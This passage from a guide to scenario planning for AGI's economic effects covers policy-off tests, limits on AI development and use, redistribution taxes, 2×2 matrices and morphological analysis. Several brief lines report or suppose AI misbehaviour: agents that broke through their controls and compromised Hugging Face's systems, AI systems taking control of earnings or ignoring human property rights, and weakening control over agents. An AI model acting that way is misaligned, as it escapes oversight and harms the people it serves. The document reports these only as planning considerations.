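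Assuming that governments do nothing makes a test less realistic and also distorts its results. Suppose unemployment reaches 10% in a policy-off scenario and 8% with a new retraining programme. The programme seems to cut unemployment by two percentage points. But with unemployment that high, ministers would probably have subsidised hiring anyway. If the subsidy alone brought the rate down to 9%, and the programme then took it to 8.5%, the programme's real contribution would be half a point. Government inaction is least plausible in the worst scenarios, so policy-off tests probably overstate the benefits of policies most there. In *Transformation Economy*, for example, AI has become the decisive political issue and large crowds protest against it.

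Scenarios are also hard to keep free of policy. Existing law still applies in the British scenarios, so as people lose their jobs in *Transformation Economy*, welfare spending rises and income tax revenue falls. *Augmented Growth* goes further, because it relies on safety standards that the Government Office for Science attributes to allies including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Britain belongs to Five Eyes, so the scenario presumably includes some action by its government.

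CFG included policy in its scenarios by making a multilateral safety agreement one of its nine parameters. This suits most of its readers, who need to know what they would do with or without such an agreement.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The scenario consists almost entirely of policy. It describes "Plan A", a deal between the US and China to delay superintelligence, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor, explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. Because the story fixes American policy at what the group considers best, an American official could not use it to test a different policy. The official could instead work backwards from the story to the steps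 it requires, an exercise called *backcasting*. A British official could treat it as an ordinary scenario, since Britain would not decide whether it happened. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

The policy-off design still seems the better starting point for a government testing its own policies. The scenarios could include the responses ministers would almost certainly make, such as longer unemployment benefits in a slump, with labels so that officials can remove them.

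### Limits on developing AI

Some regulations limit which AI systems may be developed, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Others limit how people may use those systems, such as a law that requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis. Planners often put regulation on a single axis from loose to strict, which hides this difference.

CFG's test for a safety agreement concerns only the development of models above some threshold of computing power, risk or capability. CFG counts an agreement whether it bans such models altogether or lets designated international companies build them. A "yes" can therefore mean either that nobody has the most powerful AI or that a few licensed organisations do.

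The test also requires at least 20 signatories, regardless of the treaty's effects. If the US alone stopped its companies from training larger models, the answer would be "no", although this would probably slow AI more than a treaty with a threshold that nobody was close to reaching. Kokotajlo now favours starting with American rules and then inviting China to match them, partly because he thinks Chinese progress builds largely on American progress.

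In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body would pass the test only if enough governments agreed to be bound by its decisions. A voluntary pact between AI companies would fail it, because the pact could slow only the companies that signed.

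A more useful axis would measure delay, meaning how much later a given capability arrives because of the rules. In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, a delay of ten years. *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments achieve it:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design and make them.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
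3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts and put those AI systems to work on making more powerful ones safe.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a country which hid the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead with them, so the pause cannot safely last for ever. Progress on chips and algorithms also makes dangerous AI easier to train in secret.

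A ten-year delay barely slows the economy in this scenario. The ceiling stops AI from becoming much better than the best experts, but AI at that level can already do almost any job. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, reports that American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. 80,000 Hours reports that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

Plan A also limits physical growth. Participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and allow the production of robots and computing power to at most quadruple each year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots. If robots worked day and night at human speed, 80 million of them could match the hours of more than 300 million full-time workers, about twice the number of employed people in the US. The cap might therefore slow growth, but it would do little to protect employment.

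The reviewer expects growth of 30 to 60% a year under weaker restrictions, and expects the robot cap to be hard to negotiate. A per-person limit would cut into China's lead in robots, while America would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. A large shock to jobs could also come in 2031, before the cap takes effect.

The AI Futures Project's main alternative to Plan A is Plan S, an almost complete halt of unspecified length. AI progress becomes at least ten times slower, and the economy grows much more slowly than in Plan A. If scenarios classified regulation only by how strict it is, both plans would count as strict, even though Plan A produces an extraordinary boom and Plan S prevents it.

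### Limits on using it

*Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* both leave out new British laws, so such laws cannot explain why people stay involved in most tasks in the first scenario but not the second. Firms' responses to the legal risks of using AI explain part of the difference. In *Transformation Economy*, start-ups built around AI take business from slower firms, which then accept those risks to keep up. How much a liability law deters a firm therefore depends on what the firm would lose by waiting, and a scenario should not treat the law as a fixed barrier. The Government Office for Science warns that the limits in *Augmented Growth* may stop applying to more and more occupations during the 2030s.

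The Anthropic Institute's productivity formula gives a rough idea of what the two kinds of rule would cost by 2030 in the institute's substantial scenario.

| Rule | Calculation | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 3.2% |
| Development limit: AI affects no more tasks than in 2026 (14%), but use spreads | 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Use limit: AI affects more tasks, but people use it for no more of the work on them than in 2026 (10%) | 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.45 | 0.8% |

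Here the freeze on use reduces the total gain more than the freeze on development does, because use has further to rise. In practice, use also depends on development, because people use AI more when it gets better. A real freeze on development would probably also hold down the gain from each use.

Some rules change how people use AI more than how much they use it. A requirement to keep a person involved, for example, affects how far AI substitutes for workers. In the institute's model, AI that only assists workers delivers about half the extra GDP of AI that mostly replaces them, but raises the average wage far more. A legal requirement might have worse results than the model's assistive AI, because it can keep a person in a task where they add nothing. If an official approves whatever the AI recommends, the employer pays for both but gets only the AI's output.

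Development limits affect wages mainly through timing. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that a delay would give society more time to prepare. A delay might also help workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, and eventually collapse when the rate is above 18%. Machines would do 90% of today's human tasks after roughly 12 years at 18%, or roughly 25 years at 9%. A ceiling on development that rose slowly enough could keep automation closer to 9%, which might leave wages higher for decades. Plan A instead lets most jobs go and pays people an income.

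| Scenario | Limits on development | Limits on use | Growth | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Augmented Growth* | Shared safety standards, with partial compliance | Strong, from law and custom | Back to the rates of the early 2000s | Unemployment stable |
| *Transformation Economy* | Little international enforcement | Weak, as firms accept legal risks | Almost none of the expected gain | Unemployment at recession levels |
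| Plan A | A shared ceiling and inspections | Industrial zones and a cap on robots | Over 80% a year | 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37 |

A planner who wants to include regulation as a driver should therefore use two axes. One could run from no delay to a delay of ten years or more, and the other from no restrictions on use to a legal requirement that most tasks involve a person.

### Three ways to share the gains

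Redistribution also takes several forms. A government can tax income and pay it out again, for example as a *universal basic income*, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It can spread the ownership of capital, so that more people receive profits directly. Or it can provide services such as healthcare and education.

Services can spread the gains from AI even where incomes diverge. In *Transformation Economy*, AI improves diagnosis and treatment for many citizens while others lose their jobs. A man who lost his office job might be poorer but get better medical care, and income statistics would show only the loss. If AI cut the cost of a consultation from £40 to £10, a health service could offer four times as many without any new tax. But people who lost their jobs would still need income for expenses such as rent.

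Real proposals mix these forms. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in April 2026. A national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth, and taxes would shift from payrolls to capital gains. The plan also proposes trials of a four-day week at full pay, which would spread work as well as income.

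How the government pays for a basic income matters more than the payment itself. If one person earns £20,000 and another earns £100,000, giving each of them £20,000 leaves the gap at £80,000, although the ratio of their incomes falls from five to three. If a tax on wages funds the payment, much of the money comes from other workers. A fixed payment also matters less as the economy grows. One that starts at a quarter of the average income would be worth about 6% of it after ten years of 15% growth.

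Redistribution can also affect growth. In the law firm example, total spending in Britain fell by £19 million. If the government taxed the owners £30 million more and paid the money to the former staff, spending would fall by only £7 million, because the staff spend a larger share of what they receive than the owners do. Redistribution would therefore help most in a future like *Transformation Economy*, where weak spending holds growth back. In an economy that can sell whatever it produces, this benefit would disappear, and a tax on capital might reduce investment.

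### Five futures without redistribution

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, start with scenarios that have no new policy, then add policy instruments one at a time. They define *transformative AI* as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, a stricter standard than AGI.

Their framework divides production into physical capital, such as computer chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI software can do. Neither people nor software can produce anything without machines. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI still needs people.

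| Scenario | Who ends up with the income | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Workers and owners of physical capital | Rises, then returns towards its level before AI |
| AI takes over some essential tasks | Workers and owners of physical capital | Rises, perhaps for longer, then returns in the same way |
| Transformative AI | Owners of physical capital, almost entirely | Rises until it matches inequality in the ownership of capital |
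| Dual economy: AI systems control their own earnings and buy capital | Increasingly the AI systems | May eventually fall among people, as they are left behind together |
| AI systems ignore human property rights | Whoever the AI systems choose | Depends on the AI systems |

The Gini coefficient indicates roughly how much inequality could rise in the third scenario. It is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If nearly all income came from capital, the figure for income would move towards that for wealth.

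The owners of chips and robots, rather than the owners of the AI software, would end up with the income because hardware is scarcer. Software is easy to copy, so eventually there is more of it than the available machines can run. Under the formula used earlier for machines and labour, with an elasticity of 0.5, the owners of physical capital receive 91% of income when there are ten units of cognitive work for each unit of physical capital, and 99% when there are a hundred.

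This result holds only if software keeps outpacing hardware. Growiec and colleagues also assume that physical capital and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run. Income shares would then stop changing, and software's share could stay above zero. But their case against taxing AI software depends on that share falling to zero.

### What each instrument does

In the table, the government pays out the money from every tax or permit as a basic income. *Universal basic capital* gives everyone a right to a share of capital income, for example through a public fund that owns stock in large companies.

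| Instrument | AI is a tool or takes over some tasks | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Spreads ownership, and so income | Decides most of the distribution of income |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Narrows incomes but not ownership | Narrows incomes more as the rate rises |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Like a tax on capital | Like a tax on capital |
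| Tax on land or energy | Narrows incomes a little | Narrows incomes, but less reliably than a tax on capital |
| Tax on consumption | Narrows incomes a little | Narrows incomes less than a tax on capital |
| Tax on AI services, or "token tax" | Works at first, then fades | Works at first, then fades |

In the dual economy, a government could redistribute only the income that people still controlled, and if AI systems took everything, none of the policy instruments would matter.

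Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, along with a basic income that is funded by a capital tax and rises with capital income. Capital holdings grow with the economy automatically, whereas owners would lobby to make a basic income grow more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital also works as insurance, because it pays little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI takes over most production. The holdings must not be for sale. Otherwise, a barista who was short of rent would sell hers, and ownership would become concentrated again.

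A land tax has the advantage that land cannot move abroad, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. Consumption taxes could raise much of the revenue needed during the transition, since a constant rate does not discourage investment. However, they usually fall most heavily on the poor, and they could fail after transformative AI arrives if AI systems used much of the output for purposes other than human consumption.

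Plan A relies on permits. Companies must buy one before they build a robot, so the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on profits. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the price at around $200,000 per robot in 2032. If the American government sold 80 million permits in one year, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per person, close to the $45,000 "Citizen's Dividend" that the review gives for 2032.

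The later figures are harder to believe. *Introducing Plan A* has the dividend starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, in which an economy growing by 80% a year would only slightly more than triple. A finance ministry should use these numbers only as illustration.

### How large a tax would it take?

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 45%. If output is 100, workers then earn 45 and owners of capital earn 55. To bring workers' combined income back to 60, the government has to move 15 from owners to workers, which requires a tax of 15/55, or 27%, on all capital income, on top of existing taxes. In general, with a labour share of *s* and a target of *g*, the required tax rate is (*g* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

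| Labour share | Tax on capital income that restores 60% |
|---|---|
| 56% | 9% |
| 45% | 27% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 0% | 60% |

Whether the government needs this tax depends on its aim. Workers as a group already earn about as much in the extreme scenario as they would without AI, so restoring their share of income would put them about 32% above that level. Inequality among workers may be the more urgent problem, since cognitive workers lose heavily while others gain. An equal payment to all workers would not close that gap. If the government paid everyone, including owners who do not work, and only four-fifths of the money reached workers, the tax rate would have to be 34%.

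This calculation also assumes that the government can tax all 55 units. Suppose 20 of them belong to foreign companies that pay taxes elsewhere. The rate on the remaining 35 would have to be 43%. If a fifth of that capital income then moved abroad to escape the tax, the rate would have to rise to 54%, which would give more owners a reason to leave. Wages would probably fall too, because workers would have less capital to work with.

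Growiec and colleagues think capital taxes would often need international cooperation. One proposal they discuss would base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country. An American AI company would then contribute based on its sales in Britain, even if it booked the profits elsewhere. They also point out that profits flowing abroad can reduce inequality within a country by making its owners of capital poorer. A ministry that measured only inequality could mistake this for success even as the country lost its tax base.

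Political will is the hardest part to quantify. Plan A assumes that trustworthy AI forecasters will persuade voters and politicians to support the dividend. But Kokotajlo also worries that governments will have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer need. Workers have some power to demand a share because they can strike and their taxes fund the state. They would lose much of that power as the labour share fell from 56% to 20%, while the tax they needed rose from 9% to 50%. A scenario with generous redistribution should therefore give the date the redistribution began, because it is more plausible that a government would act while most income still came from wages than after that.

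## Crossing two drivers: the four-box matrix

Planners who know the range of each driver still have to combine the drivers into scenarios. The usual way is to pick two, draw them as crossing lines and write a scenario for each of the four boxes. The result is a *scenario matrix*, often called a 2×2. Guides such as *How to build foresight scenarios* (2006) and UNDP's *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios* describe much the same steps:

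1. Agree on the decision that the scenarios should inform.
2. List the drivers, set aside those whose outcome is fairly certain, and choose two critical uncertainties that can vary independently.
3. Describe both ends of each axis.
4. Cross the axes and give each box a memorable name.
5. Write a story for each box that leads there from today.
6. List early signs that one of the stories has begun.

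Writing the story for each box takes most of the effort. UNDP's example crosses the pace of technology adoption with social cohesion, and it describes the box with slow adoption and high cohesion as "a unified but technologically stagnant society", which only restates the two values. A story also has to explain why adoption stalled and what kept people together, because a policy could change those things.

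The café owner wrote her three scenarios without a grid. If she crosses the tram with the offices, she finds two futures she had missed: full offices without a tram, and a tram with empty offices. But the grid puts the endless roadworks and the conversion of the offices into flats in the same box, because both mean no tram and no office workers. The roadworks could ruin her, while the flats would bring people who buy breakfast at weekends.

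### Why two axes became the custom

*The current state of scenario development* (2007) traces the matrix to Pierre Wack at Shell in the 1970s, whereas Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, trace it to Jay Ogilvy, a co-founder of the Global Business Network. Both credit Peter Schwartz with popularising it. By 2007, consultants used it by default, although they had more than two dozen techniques to choose from.

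Scenario builders cross two drivers largely for convenience. FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty*, a workshop guide from a network of art and research studios, allows up to three axes but recommends two, because participants struggle to keep more dimensions in their heads. Each added two-ended axis also doubles the number of boxes, so five drivers would need 32 stories. *Scenario Building*, from the French futures organisation Futuribles, adds that the technique is quick and lets planners check a policy against a range of environments.

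### AI progress and workforce readiness

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a typical example. It crosses the pace of AI progress (exponential or incremental) with how many workers have the skills for an AI-driven economy. Its four futures are set in 2030.

| Scenario | AI progress | Workers' skills | Work | Growth and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supercharged Progress* | Exponential | Widespread | Many occupations vanish and new ones grow fast, with people supervising AI agents | World growth nears double digits; wages fall in most sectors |
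| *The Age of Displacement* | Exponential | Limited | Firms automate because they lack skilled staff; technology does over half of all tasks | Productivity surges; unemployment spikes and wages fall worldwide |
| *Co-Pilot Economy* | Incremental | Widespread | People work in teams with AI, and jobs change more often than they disappear | Productivity grows faster than in the early 2020s; some wage gaps narrow |
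| *Stalled Progress* | Incremental | Limited | Automation mainly replaces routine roles; skilled trades gain value | Growth is patchy; AI squeezes wages, though many skilled workers gain |

Wages fall or come under pressure in three of the four scenarios, including *Supercharged Progress*, where skills reduce unemployment but do not protect most people's pay. AGI remains a looming risk in that scenario, so a planner who expects it before 2030 would need scenarios from outside this set.

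The forum ends with nine "no-regret" strategies that should help a business in any of the four scenarios. They include small experiments, better data, partnerships, and investment in human–AI collaboration and AI agents. The scenarios support some of these strategies better than others. The forum recommends data standards or data infrastructure in three of the four. But a business that invested heavily in human–AI collaboration or AI agents could well regret it. In *The Age of Displacement*, few opportunities for people and AI to work together remain by 2030. In *Stalled Progress*, large networks of AI agents fail to spread beyond a few leading companies, and overspending on AI is one of the main risks.

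Planners may also not be able to tell which box is approaching, even if they watch both axes closely. The forum's indicator for AI capability is the average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. That score was already 84.2 out of 100, which leaves too little room to distinguish exponential from incremental progress. The forum found no standard global measure of workers' AI skills.

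The same figure can support different scenarios. *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*, by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, crosses the size of AI's impact with whether firms use it to do the same work more cheaply or to do more. If the impact is large, the boxes are *The Displacement Crisis* and *The Great Transformation*. If it is gradual, they are *The Slow Squeeze* and *The Augmentation Economy*. O'Reilly looks for "news from the future", meaning events that fit one box better than the others. He places a 56% wage premium for workers with AI skills in *The Augmentation Economy*, where the gains flow broadly. The World Economic Forum uses the same premium as the starting point for widening inequality in its scenario *Supercharged Progress*. Planners should therefore agree in advance which scenario a given sign would support.

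### Sharing the gains as an axis

Peter Frase's book *Four Futures* (2016) makes distribution one of its two axes. *The Economics of AI*, an interactive essay based on the book, explains that one axis runs from scarcity to abundance and the other from hierarchy to equality. Frase assumes in all four futures that machines can do most work, and that environmental limits determine whether there is scarcity or abundance.

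| | Abundance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | *Communism*: machines produce plenty, and everyone shares it | *Socialism*: people share limited resources and plan their use |
| Hierarchy | *Rentism*: there is plenty, but owners of patents and copyrights charge for it | *Exterminism*: resources are short, and the rich no longer need the poor as workers |

The essay renames the *Communism* box *Prosperity*. The combination of axis values stays the same, but some readers who would have rejected the scenario under its old name will now want to live in it, and they may decide this before reading the story.

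Freethink's *The AGI economy is coming faster than you think* keeps the distribution axis but crosses it with the pace of adoption. Rapid adoption leads to a *Shared Upswing* if the gains spread widely and an *Oligarchic Boom* if a few people capture them. If a shortage of electricity slows adoption and keeps the gains in a few places, the result is *Stalled Striation*. The article does not discuss how gradual adoption with widely shared gains might come about.

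The article's worked example for 2030 falls in *Oligarchic Boom*. Entry-level white-collar employment shrinks by perhaps 30%, people near the top earn 15% more, the median stays flat and the bottom quarter lose income. AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth from 2027. The article puts the total gain by 2030 at about 6%, but four years at that rate add up to only about 4%. This boom is far smaller than the near-double-digit growth in *Supercharged Progress*, so similar-sounding scenarios from different grids can describe very different economies.

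Freethink suggests shared ownership of AI companies and a tax on computing power to pay for retraining. Both policies would move the world along the distribution axis, so a government able to adopt them would be using the grid to choose a goal.

### Boxes with little in them

A grid gives every box the same space, even when the drivers are correlated. Suppose the café owner thinks the tram and full offices each have a 50% chance. If they were independent, each box would have a 25% chance. But a tram attracts employers. If the offices have a 90% chance of filling with a tram and a 10% chance without one, the boxes where both or neither happen have a 45% chance each, and the two mixed boxes have a 5% chance each. If she worked equally on all four boxes, half her effort would go to the mixed boxes, which have a combined chance of 10%.

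The World Economic Forum's axes seem to be linked in this way. Slow AI progress gives schools and employers time to catch up, and in *Co-Pilot Economy* early job losses prompt investment in training. In *Supercharged Progress*, countries have to redesign education radically within about five years, while the occupations they are training people for disappear. That is possible, but less plausible than fast AI progress with unprepared workers.

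Both boxes in a row can also become implausible. Freethink considers rapid adoption close to inevitable, which would leave only two of its four boxes plausible. The forum's incremental row looks less likely than it did in January 2026, given the mathematics problems AI has solved since, although a chip shortage or an agreement to slow down could make it more likely again. If planners come to regard one end of an axis as settled, they should treat it as an assumption and use the axis for a less certain driver.

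O'Reilly avoids one such link by combining two drivers he had considered crossing, AI's capability and the speed of its adoption, into a single axis for the size of AI's impact. On that axis, very capable AI that few people use looks the same as mediocre AI that everyone uses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Arms Race* scenario, where laboratories keep their best models secret, would be hard to place on his grid.

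An unlikely box can still be worth developing into a scenario if it would do enough damage. The box with a tram and empty offices might be the café owner's worst case, since her rent could rise without any lunch trade to pay for it. She should keep the scenario and remember that it has a 5% chance, which the grid does not show.

### Drivers that nobody put on an axis

Every scenario still assumes some value for a driver left off the grid, and writers often choose that value without noticing. In the World Economic Forum's exponential scenarios, regulation lags behind AI or gives way to competition, while in its incremental scenarios rules multiply or tighten. Regulation has in effect become part of the AI axis, and none of the four scenarios combines fast AI with strict and effective rules, a combination found in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

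New events can expose such gaps. In *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (2026), Scott Snyder of the Wharton School lists recent signals that point in different directions, including AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident matters to any business that uses agents, but it reveals little about how skilled the workforce is or how widely the gains will spread. To use it as an early sign, a planner would need an axis for security or control.

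During fieldwork at Dutch planning agencies between 2001 and 2005, researchers watched professionals turn open questions into fixed assumptions (van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007, *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty*). In one meeting, futurists discussed effects on health and ecosystems that they knew to be very uncertain, and one of them replaced the unknown effects with an official European norm. When a colleague accused him of hiding behind the norm, he agreed, called it practical and added that "we have got rid of that very large uncertainty".

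O'Reilly's answer is to repeat the exercise with other axes. The World Economic Forum does something similar by including a separate paper on geoeconomics and technology in the same series. Two grids cover more drivers than one, but they do not show how the futures combine. Four scenarios about jobs and four about geopolitics make 16 pairs, and the reader has to work out which of them make sense. An easier precaution is to write down the value of every important driver in each box. A table of these values would show the link between fast AI and weak regulation before anyone wrote the stories.

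### Everyone's favourite box

If each axis has a good end and a bad end, one box combines both good ends, and the discussion tends to turn to how to reach it. O'Reilly tells business leaders to aim for *The Great Transformation* and says they will do better even if everyone else chooses otherwise. Freethink's policy proposals are all meant to bring about *Shared Upswing*.

A firm can reasonably aim its strategy at one box, but it needs to test that strategy in the others too. The decision to expand instead of cutting staff is partly the firm's own, but in *The Displacement Crisis*, unemployment could pass 10%. A company that had hired staff to serve new customers might then run out of money sooner than a competitor that had cut its costs. O'Reilly cites a finding that the companies gaining most from AI focus on growth, but those companies were not selling during a slump.

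The forum reduces the problem by listing risks and opportunities for every scenario. *Supercharged Progress* includes strained power grids and weakening control over AI agents, while *The Age of Displacement* includes opportunities for very lean firms. Planners can also choose axes on which both ends have drawbacks. Most people would clearly prefer one end of an axis from equality to hierarchy, whereas an axis from cash payments to shared ownership involves a trade-off, because cash reaches people sooner but ownership keeps pace with profits.

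### How planners use the axes in practice

*Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (van 't Klooster and van Asselt, 2006) reports on two years of observing futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The axes did not align the group's different views of the future, although textbooks justify the matrix by saying that agreeing on axes does this. Members of the group saw the axes as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" or a "foundation", and these three interpretations existed side by side.

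The metaphors imply different rules for writing. If the axes are a backbone, they hold the finished story together, so every important event should follow from them. If they are a scaffold, writers can discard them once the story is complete. If they are a foundation, they stay in place, but writers can build on them freely. Two writers who agree on both axes could therefore disagree about the bursting "AI bubble" in *Co-Pilot Economy*. Neither axis is about financial markets, so a writer who treats the axes as a backbone would want to remove the crash, while one who treats them as a foundation would consider it a useful addition.

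Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found similar variation among planners trained in the same tradition. They contrast two readings of the matrix, as a grid or as frames. Roughly, a grid generates scenarios from combinations of values, while frames offer different ways of seeing the situation. They don't reject the method, but they want planners to choose a reading openly and to stop assuming that the technique is easy.

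This distinction weakens some of the objections. An almost empty box is a serious fault in a grid meant to map the possibilities, but it matters less in one meant to make a ministry question its assumptions. Planners can also draw the axes after writing the scenarios. CFG places its five scenarios on axes for the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development to show how they differ. With five scenarios and four quadrants, it did not need to invent a story to fill a box.

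Van 't Klooster later co-wrote official guidance at the Dutch agency that absorbed the institute she had studied. In that guidance, *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy*, Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2019) conclude that no single method is best and warn that researchers tend to reuse the one they know. The matrix seems a good choice when a group has only an afternoon and two drivers clearly dominate the decision. The case for it is much weaker with AGI, where at least five drivers matter.

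### Growth and redistribution on one grid

An American supermarket chain deciding how many shops to build by 2030 controls neither growth nor redistribution, so both can be axes. The growth axis can run from the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with annual growth of 2.4% in 2030, to their extreme scenario, with 15.4%. The redistribution axis can run from no new policy to a tax on capital income that restores workers' share of national income to 60%. If output without AI would have been 100, and the tax does not reduce output, workers' combined income is as follows.

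| | No new redistribution | Tax restores workers' share to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (output 101.6) | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Fast growth (output 132.4) | 59.8 | 79.4 |

With slow growth, the two boxes are almost the same because workers' share has hardly fallen. With fast growth, redistribution gives workers a third more to spend. The chain therefore needs three scenarios, and its sales depend much more on tax policy if AI succeeds than if it disappoints.

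The grid works only because its second axis is a policy. An axis running from equal to unequal incomes would be closely tied to growth, since the labour share falls furthest in the fastest-growing scenario. The box for fast growth with equal incomes would then be nearly empty unless its story included a new tax.

The table leaves out conflict, which could change every number in it. In the box with fast growth and redistribution, the tax raises 19.6. If rivalry with China led the government to spend half of that on weapons and secure data centres, workers' income would be about 69.6 instead of 79.4, leaving aside any extra wages in those industries. The world would still be in the same box, because the growth and tax rates would not have changed.

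Slow growth with strong redistribution is even more ambiguous. It could describe a peaceful country where AI has disappointed and the government tops up wages, or a country cut off from Taiwan's chips, with high wartime taxes and rationed food. The supermarket chain could safely open shops in the peaceful country, but in the blockade it would need larger stocks and suppliers closer to home. A third axis for conflict would separate these futures, but the chain would then have eight boxes to fill.

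## Crossing many drivers and removing combinations that do not fit

Crossing all five drivers, with two values each, would give the supermarket chain 32 combinations. That is too many to plan with, but some of them may describe futures that could not happen. *Morphological analysis* means listing every combination of driver values and removing those that do not fit together. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes later uses, from engineering design to policy analysis and creative writing.

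### Checking two values at a time

Suppose growth is low or high, conflict is absent or open, AI complements workers or substitutes for them, regulation is loose or strict, and redistribution is small or large. These five drivers give 32 combinations. Planners use a *consistency check* to judge whether two driver values can hold in the same future, because it is hard to tell whether five values could all hold at once, and harder to explain the answer to a colleague.

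Five drivers with two values each make ten pairs, and each pair of drivers has four pairs of values, so the planner has 40 questions to answer. One is whether high growth can occur alongside open conflict. If the planner decides that it can't, they remove every combination containing both values. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of these, because the other three drivers can each take two values.

Ruling out another pair may remove fewer than eight more combinations, because some of those containing that pair are already gone. The table shows three choices for the second pair.

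| Ruled out in addition to high growth with open conflict | Driver in common | Combinations in both groups of eight | Removed in total | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution with strict regulation | None | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| High growth with strict regulation | Growth, at the same value | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Low growth with substitution | Growth, at opposite values | 0 | 16 | 16 |

No future has both high and low growth, so two exclusions that use opposite values never overlap. Together they remove half of the futures.

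With only five drivers, checking pairs saves no work, because there are more pairs than combinations. It does save work when there are more drivers, since nine two-valued drivers produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. If the Government Office for Science used all five points on each of its six current axes, it would have 15,625 combinations and 375 pairs.

### Good and bad reasons for an exclusion

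Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, divides the reasons for ruling out a pair into logical, empirical and normative. Logical contradictions follow from the definitions. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, for example, a plan to build only in the largest cities contradicted a promise of equal shelter for everyone. Empirical exclusions depend on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that nobody can yet prevent earthquakes. Normative exclusions remove pairs that could happen but shouldn't. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, ruled out giving crews specialised equipment without the training to use it.

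Few of the 40 pairs for AGI are logical contradictions, so most exclusions would have to rest on evidence about economies with AGI, which is thin. Zwicky marked each pair as possible or impossible. Ritchey adds a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely, which seems to suit most of the doubtful pairs here better.

*Transformation Economy* combines low growth with high substitution, and weak spending could plausibly hold growth back for at least the first year or two, even as machines take over much of the work. A planner might rule out this pair on the grounds that displaced workers can produce something else, so output has to rise. Doing so would remove eight futures, including every one in which a government must support large numbers of displaced workers without the tax revenue from a boom.

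Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, urges planners to stay open to combinations that at first seem impossible or "just plain weird". Before removing a pair of values, planners can ask someone to write three sentences explaining how both came about. If the explanation is reasonable, the pair should stay.

Planners can also exclude too much by counting the same link twice. Suppose a planner believes that open conflict always leads to strict regulation, and that strict regulation prevents substitution. He rules out futures that combine conflict with loose regulation, and those that combine strict regulation with substitution. This already removes every future with both conflict and substitution, but he rules out that pair as well. The extra exclusion changes nothing while he holds both beliefs.

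Later he reads *Arms Race*, in which rival governments set safety concerns aside, and decides that conflict can occur with loose regulation after all. Four futures that combine conflict, loose regulation and substitution should return, but his unnecessary third exclusion still rules them out. Ritchey tells planners to avoid this by asking whether two drivers affect each other directly before they look for conflicts between their values.

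### How the British set went from 32 combinations to five

For its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science had five axes and considered only the two ends of each, which also gave 32 combinations. It tested each end of every axis against the ends of the others and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting. The office consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government over the whole project.

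Just four judgements about which values cannot go together can cut 32 combinations to 13 if they form a chain, for example if a high value on one of the five axes always rules out a high value on the next. A mistake in one of those judgements could wrongly remove several futures.

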